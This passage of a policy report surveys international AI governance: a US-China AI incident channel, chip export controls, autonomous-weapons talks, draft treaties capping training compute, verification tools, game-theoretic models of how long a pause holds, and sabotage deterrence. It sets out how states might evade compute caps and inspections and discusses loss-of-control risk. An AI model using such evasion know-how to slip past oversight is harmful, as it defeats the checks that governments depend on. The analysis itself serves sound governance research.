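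The AI channel is also unfinished by comparison. The 1963 agreement specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio link, and each government agreed to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 the two governments added a list of events that each had to report at once, including any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. From 1988 they ran permanently staffed centres to exchange such notices. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

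A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The planned memorandum between the American and Chinese armed forces may help, but the Americans already had a way to call on both occasions.

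AI adds difficulties that Johnson and Kosygin did not face. Each of them controlled the forces he was explaining, but an AI accident would probably begin inside a company, which might not notice it or might keep it quiet. A government can therefore give early warning only if it requires companies to report accidents. A warning may also reveal how capable a secret model is or how poorly it was guarded. Finally, a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent, and the other side could not quickly check this.

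Even a perfect communication channel between governments would not slow an arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew nearly tenfold between 1963, when the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union opened, and its peak in 1986. The hotline was well worth having because it lowered the risk that a misunderstanding would start a war, but limiting missiles required separate negotiations and missiles that could be counted.

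### Chips, sanctions and the wish to win

While the two governments were setting up their dialogue, the United States was also trying to keep China behind. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has changed the limits many times, both tightening and loosening them. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best.

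The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy when Bessent returned from Shenzhen. He said Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own, and he thought China was probably many years behind. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened the controls again. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips.

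Other disputes add to the distrust. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Shortly before the May summit, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. After Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic parts.

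Bessent argues that competition does not affect the understanding on military AI, and there is some precedent. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet Union while still negotiating limits on missiles with it. But the two sides agreed to those limits when their arsenals were roughly equal. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when it would have preserved a large American lead, and Chinese officials could suspect that a limit on AI is meant to do the same. Asia Times describes Chinese commentators who believe that Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing the race. They expect more restrictions whatever China agrees to, and think these will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient.

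President Trump's view is probably the greatest obstacle to anything stronger than a communication channel. In July 2026 he told reporters that America's goal must be "to dominate the future", and that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP. Someone who believes this sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma. He can consistently support a warning line, because it would not slow AI development, but he would have much less reason to accept a treaty limiting the most capable systems.

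### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on military AI concern weapons that can select and attack a target without further human action. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Members began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a group of government experts. In 2019 the members adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

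In 2023 the members told the experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and to report by the convention's review conference in November 2026. Many governments favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and limiting the rest, for example in where and for how long they may operate. The group works by consensus, so Russia, the United States, India or any other member can block a text. Even if the group had fully succeeded in 2026, governments would still have had to negotiate the treaty itself.

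In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 to call for the talks to be completed. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments did this with nuclear weapons in 2017, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined the resulting ban.

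Meetings started by the Netherlands and South Korea have tried a softer approach, with declarations on the responsible use of military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

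This is roughly what Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts. The same drone can fly under a pilot's control or choose its own targets, and the difference may be a software update that no satellite can see. An inspector would have to examine the code, which would also reveal how the weapon finds its targets and how an enemy might fool it. The war in Ukraine has also made autonomous drones more valuable, because they can keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to their operators.

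### Britain's Manchester Compact

The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and will use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

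Human control of AI should be the easiest of these to agree on. Xi asked for it in Shenzhen, nine days after Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". But both can support the phrase because it does not yet require anything. Independent checks would require much more, because companies and countries would have to let outsiders examine their models.

The G20 is an awkward place to ask for that. It decides by consensus, its declarations are not binding, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI, as Stan reports. China would prefer the UN. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Putting the principles first weakens his case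 abroad, because Britain will be asking others to accept checks that it has not yet written into a dedicated AI law.

Disclosing incidents looks like the most promising part. It would not slow anyone's research, and the United States and China have already accepted the principle between themselves. If G20 members made their companies report serious accidents, under a shared definition of "serious", governments would also have reports to send through the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open.

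## Proposed agreements to limit frontier AI, and what they would have to verify

Talks between governments have produced no limit on frontier AI, but researchers outside government have drafted proposals. Two of the most detailed aim to stop or slow the race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. One is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The other is Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Both would require the United States and China to check each other's computing.

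### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the computation used to train an AI model. The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. People could keep using existing models.

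To make the cap enforceable, the treaty would also control *compute*, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would need two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only a week or two to reach 10²², so the rule protects the upper limit much better than the lower one.

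The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join. Countries that refused would face export controls and sanctions, followed by action to disrupt their work if these failed. Scher and colleagues would lift the limits only after researchers had shown for years that they could solve *alignment* problems, meaning problems in making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend for it. That might take decades. They concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI and create powers that governments could abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. They therefore describe a staged version that begins with transparency.

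### Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. According to the economist Li Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

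In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, all AI research would be public. According to its introduction, this would let governments see what developers were doing and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country would also deliberately leave its data centres open to destruction by the others.

Plan A is slow only compared with the pace its authors expect without it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

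The two designs differ on when to stop development. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards anybody with a copy and enough chips could run it, and inspectors would have to police the use of AI as well as its training. They also think nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Plan A lets development continue until AI matches the best human scientists, so its inspectors would have the harder job of policing both training and use. In return, the world would get most of the medical and economic benefits much sooner.

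### Who wants to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

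Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, details a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

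These requests are far more modest than either treaty design. The employees want the means to slow down, and Amodei wants delays of months under American law, whereas Plan A has a five-year pause and the draft treaty might last for decades. Public opinion leans the same way as the employees. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. The question did not cover whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

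### Whether anyone could inspect AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that a system is military will be hidden in its code, and even a limited look at the code might reveal how other weapons or commercial products work. The problem would remain even after governments learned what AI can do and agreed that they wanted limits.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, make a similar point with an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for showing that an AI system will do no harm.

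A cap on training compute avoids much of this difficulty because inspectors do not need to know what a model is for. A run above the limit is illegal whether a hospital or an air force ordered it. The American consultants of 1946 used the same idea when they proposed to ban all national uranium mining, whatever its purpose.

Large training runs also leave physical traces because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can deny chips to a buyer and can quantify computing. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the most advanced production.

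This answers Vaynman and Volpe well for large training runs, but it does little for military AI in general. A drone's software can run on a small chip that no inspector would find. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements but predicts severe political difficulties with mobile devices such as weapons. Even in a large data centre, the chips may be doing work for banks and armies. Inspectors therefore need to measure how much computing takes place without seeing what is being computed, or they will face the trade-off between transparency and security again.

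### What inspectors could use today

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts the possible methods by the cooperation they require. A state can use satellites and spies without permission, needs the other side's consent for inspections, and needs an agreement about hardware before it can rely on special chips. Ansari rates 20 methods by how close they are to working:

| Readiness | Method | Main weakness |
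|---|---|---|
| **Usable now** | Inspecting data centres and counting chips | Needs access and many inspectors |
| **Usable now** | Measuring electricity use and heat | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| **Usable now** | Recognising training from cloud companies' records | 95 per cent accurate in tests, but nobody has tested it properly against cheats |
| **Needs engineering** | Registering every advanced chip | Does not by itself find chips already sold |
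| **Needs engineering** | Locating chips by the delay in their replies | An owner might build equipment to fake the location |
| **Needs research** | Meters on the chip that count operations | No working prototype |
| **Needs research** | Records that prove how a developer trained a model | Methods are at an early stage |
| **Speculative** | Training that starts only when several governments approve it electronically | No prototype, and no plan for a government that fails to reply |

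Counting chips is the simplest verification method. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start at once if governments let them in, and could leave cameras to check that no chips leave the building.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can be no more than 150 km away. A few dozen servers might be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

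To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and a record of the data used. Inspectors could then repeat a few stretches of the training and check whether they get the same result. A match would show that the declared training took place, but would not by itself show that the developer had no other chips.

The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A meter that a hostile government could not tamper with would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become common. If work began now, such meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, in time for Plan A's pause in 2035 but too late for its deal in 2029. Ansari also warns that chip production may spread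 to more countries in the meantime, which would make it harder to insist on meters.

Engineers have begun to test some of the methods. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot system that records the traffic between chips and reruns some of the computation, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It runs on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team publishes its results, including the failures. These are early steps, since a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

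If governments agreed on a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down, as David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. An idle data centre is much easier to check than one that may answer customers' questions but may not train a new model. David, a self-described non-expert, sees the new verification tools mainly as a way to switch the data centres back on. A shutdown would cost the owners a fortune, so governments would be more willing to sign if better tools let the data centres keep running.

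Specialists in nuclear arms control likewise recommend preparing early. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) advises governments to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. According to Gan's summary, Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification stresses quick detection and rules that the parties can update as the technology changes. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to build a fully verifiable data centre and wants the intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without permission.

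### Hidden clusters, better algorithms and stolen models

Whether anyone can find a hidden cluster depends largely on its size. In one branch of Plan A, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. If the hidden chips were actual H100s, they would draw about 350 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, and satellites could detect the heat. The 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

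The hidden project would also be slow. About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario are used for AI research, so the secret project has 0.5 per cent of the research compute. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it would advance at about 7 per cent of the speed of everyone else combined. But during a pause everyone else has stopped, so a slow project could still overtake them if it stayed hidden long enough.

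A cheat might also spread training over many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but the method is improving and could make a rule about large clusters much less useful.

Better algorithms weaken a cap on computing even if nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors who began by monitoring every group of more than 16 chips would have to monitor groups of about five after one year, two after two years and single chips after three. Some advances bring larger drops, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, which cut the computing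 needed by a factor of about seven.

For this reason the draft treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Its drafters dislike banning research but think that limiting compute alone would fail. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research ban is the weakest part of the design, because an algorithm can fit on a few sheets of paper and, as AI systems take over more of the research, a government breaking the ban will need fewer people who might report it.

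Ansari lists other ways around a cap. A developer can improve an existing model with a series of smaller training runs, train a new model on a stronger model's answers, or enlarge a model after its first training. It can also use more computing power for each answer, which improves the results without further training.

Theft is the quickest way round a pause. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it gets the result of a huge training run without needing the data centre. Inspectors could count every chip in the thief's country and find nothing wrong. Any pause would therefore need much better security at AI companies, especially if it left very capable models in use, as Plan A's would. Plan A also favours making progress with more compute instead of better algorithms, since a hidden project can copy a method much more easily than it can obtain a hundred million chips.

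### How long a pause could last

Gan has worked out how good the monitoring would need to be, using a model with a leading country and a follower. If one country pauses while the other secretly goes on, the cheat gains an advantage. The table gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

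In Gan's model, two countries choosing whether to pause or advance AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes that each values survival at 1 and sole control of AI at a further 4, and that they share control equally if both pause or both advance. Gan also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do, and that developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. On these assumptions, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control.

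A country that keeps to the agreement gets 2.5. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't notice in time. If the other does notice, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0, as in a race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance that they discover it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, so *w* is 12 and *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme.

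Each country also has to gain more from the agreement than it loses to monitoring. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, findings a month. Since 0.032 is below this limit, the agreement can begin.

It then becomes harder to keep. In the model both countries stop improving their AI but go on installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with and catches up sooner:

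| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement fails after 18.9 months, when the response window falls below 6.9 months and the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a country that cheated to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. The agreement also fails sooner, after 10.9 months, if the leader needs two months to restart its programme.

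These dates depend on the assumed payoffs and on other assumptions. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, which few defence ministers would accept. Gan counts the money and staff needed for monitoring but not the danger of letting a rival's inspectors in. On the other hand, the model treats a country as having lost once its rival passes it, even if the lead is temporary. With Gan's numbers, a leader that waited for the end of the three-year pause would still reach the final stage of development first.

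A greater danger from AI can make the agreement harder to enforce. Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from a simulation of the scenario, in which a race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With these risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart, and the follower, knowing this, would have no reason to fear detection. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the original cost of monitoring, an agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

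The finding that the response window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it assumes only that chips accumulate during the pause and that more chips make a secret programme faster. A treaty could slow the shrinking by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. The draft by Scher and colleagues tracks new chips but lets factories go on making them, so the window would probably shrink under it too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if chips and the factories that make them were dismantled, a cheat would need a decade or more to rebuild, but they judged that this would cost too much.

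### Pausing alone, and rivals of equal strength

The United States could pause alone only briefly before losing its lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

In Gan's model, a leader can pause for twice as long as its lead before the follower catches up. The follower makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. A follower six months behind therefore takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If policy halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, this rises to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity, as restrictions on chip sales might do, raises it to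 only 13.3 months. In this model, security against theft prolongs a pause more than restricting chip sales does.

A 12-month American pause could also be worthwhile if companies spent it on safety research. It cuts the simulated chance of global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, while a mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27 per cent. A mutual pause can last longer, and one of 24 months cuts the chance to 7 per cent. But all these results assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country carries on regardless, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent after the American pause and 79 per cent after the 24-month mutual pause.

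Slowing down at the wrong moment can do harm. Gan tests a rule that lets researchers use only AI models that are some months old, similar to the waiting period in Amodei's plan. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 per cent. But when a rival is racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent, because it slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous and the less careful follower can catch up. The effect depends on the length of the delay, so this result does not show that 60 to 90 days would be too long. It does suggest that an American waiting period would work much better if China had one too.

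Rivals of similar strength find it harder to agree. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating then takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries will pay for unless the cost falls. If they are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement lasts 12.4 months if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a lasting advantage, but it never begins if six months is enough.

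Missile limits followed the opposite pattern, becoming possible only when the two arsenals were roughly equal. By then each side could retaliate after any attack, so a few hidden missiles would not have won a war. If a short lead in AI could be decisive, equality would not protect against cheating in the same way. This is a problem for Plan A, which calls for publishing research so that others can catch up. Open research would make secret work easier to notice, but it would also leave less time to respond to it.

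Gan finds that the two countries can make an agreement last longer by including safety research in it. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Inspectors who already visit the data centres might be able to check this research at little extra cost.

### How an agreement would end

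Governments will be reluctant to sign a limit on AI if they cannot see how it would be lifted. Finke looked for guidance in earlier treaties, from the Washington naval limits to the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mainly cover members that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, and governments could vote to extend it. But companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend the time preparing to race when it did. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about how to weigh mass unemployment against the risk of losing control of AI, and might not want to hand over that decision. Governments could also give the council a list of unsolved technical problems and lift the limit once researchers had solved them,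 although this might not make AI safe.

Finke recommends combining these. The limit would last for a fixed period, and an organisation set up at the start would use that time to work out when development could safely resume. The members would then raise the limit in steps. Scher and colleagues also want an expert consensus before lifting theirs, but they set no date, because they think a pause of five years might be too short.

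Any member could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has enough chips for a training run at the limit and has started building a data centre for them. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume its own work before the outsider was ready. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites had longer notice periods, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months.

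This reasoning applies to a member that leaves because of an outsider. The remaining members would want more warning if one of their own left to race, since it could spend the four months gathering chips and staff. They would also need to avoid a loophole found in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When North Korea left that treaty in 2003, it gave only one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993, before suspending its withdrawal.

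## Courses other than a treaty limit: deterrence, a decisive lead, defence and a shared project

Some writers think the world could survive the arrival of superintelligence without a treaty that limits AI. Their proposals range from threatening a rival's data centres to building the technology jointly.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing. If a state seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the rest, the others would sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not try. The paper called this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear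 attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why rivals would want to sabotage a state's AI projects and how they could. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure the others. Sabotage would be feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. An attacker could start by secretly interfering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. Escalating in steps would give the target several chances to stop. The clearest trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

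*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares an AI race with nuclear deterrence, which helps to show what sabotage would have to achieve. Suppose a surprise nuclear attack costs *I* to mount. With probability π it destroys the enemy's missiles and brings a gain of *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. Attacking is worthwhile only if *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, an attack with an even chance of success must bring a gain of more than 102. If submarines reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the gain must be more than 910. In the paper's model of an AI race, by contrast, *D* does not affect the decision, because waiting does not make a state any safer. Sabotage could restore some deterrence, but only if it succeeds in making a racing state less likely to win.

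In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, which drafted the strict treaty on training compute, sets out seven conditions for such a threat to work. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line. Its rivals must be able to explain the line in advance and see when the state crosses it. They need the means and the will to respond, and the harm from the response must outweigh what the state hoped to gain. Finally, the state's leaders must weigh harms against gains when they decide what to do.

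MIRI doubts that sabotage meets most of these conditions. Companies automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear day when they cross the line. A model trained for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. If the last step takes only days or weeks, other states have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

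Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers keep copies of their models and can restart an interrupted training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed both sides. A state that expects sabotage to cause only a delay may race anyway. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten wider damage, which could lead to war.

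Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that each would anxiously watch the other's progress for signs of danger, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a victim might not know who had attacked it.

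Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. Ambiguous threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested the exact threshold. Attribution matters less, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. Their best argument is that the fear of a rival's superintelligence could lead to attacks whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so governments should at least discuss their red lines beforehand.

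However, the plan depends on data centres staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if they became hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A company that is easy to sabotage is probably also easy to rob, and a rival that stole its model would gain much of what the threats were meant to deny it.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That example is discouraging, because inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will eventually develop into verification and enforceable agreements. On that view, sabotage is a way to get rivals to negotiate and to punish cheating afterwards, so it is less of an alternative to a treaty than it first appears.

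### Winning first and setting the rules

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in June 2024. He thought superintelligence could give its owner overwhelming power, which a dictatorship might use to rule permanently, so he argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. In his view, a "healthy lead" would let the country slow down at the most dangerous moment to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

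In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* quotes an estimate from the paper that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic, an American AI company, would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, though that does not make its argument wrong.

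The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of the case for a decisive lead. In a race between two bitter enemies who know each other's capabilities, raising the lead from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 90 to 40 per cent. In Gan's model, a country with a longer lead can also pause for longer.

A safe lead is difficult to secure, though, and America's lead is only about seven months despite its large advantage in chips. The Decoder reports that Anthropic blames the short lead partly on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of American computing power in foreign data centres.

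Trying harder to win may also narrow the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Public behaviour is limited evidence of what a secretive government is doing, but it is a reason not to assume that the race has already begun.

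A country about to lose the AI race might attack first. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a war between the United States and China is already possible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity tended to favour measures against China's AI progress.

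A lead large enough to protect a democracy from foreign dictators could also help someone become a dictator at home. Amodei acknowledges this danger. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he would absolutely forbid democracies to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. He also worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", meaning too few people who could stop an abuse by refusing to take part.

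Finally, a lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to be careful. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. Supporters of a lead can reply that a Chinese victory might be worse. That is a good reason for the United States not to fall far behind, but it does not justify giving up safety to extend a lead it already has.

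### Building protective technologies first

Better algorithms may eventually make any limit on computing ineffective. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes a more general version of this worry, Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*. It holds that if scientific progress continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. Sandberg finds that bans work best on technologies that need large, visible facilities, that few people want, or that a single authority can control. They tend to fail when many people want a technology and can develop it cheaply out of sight.

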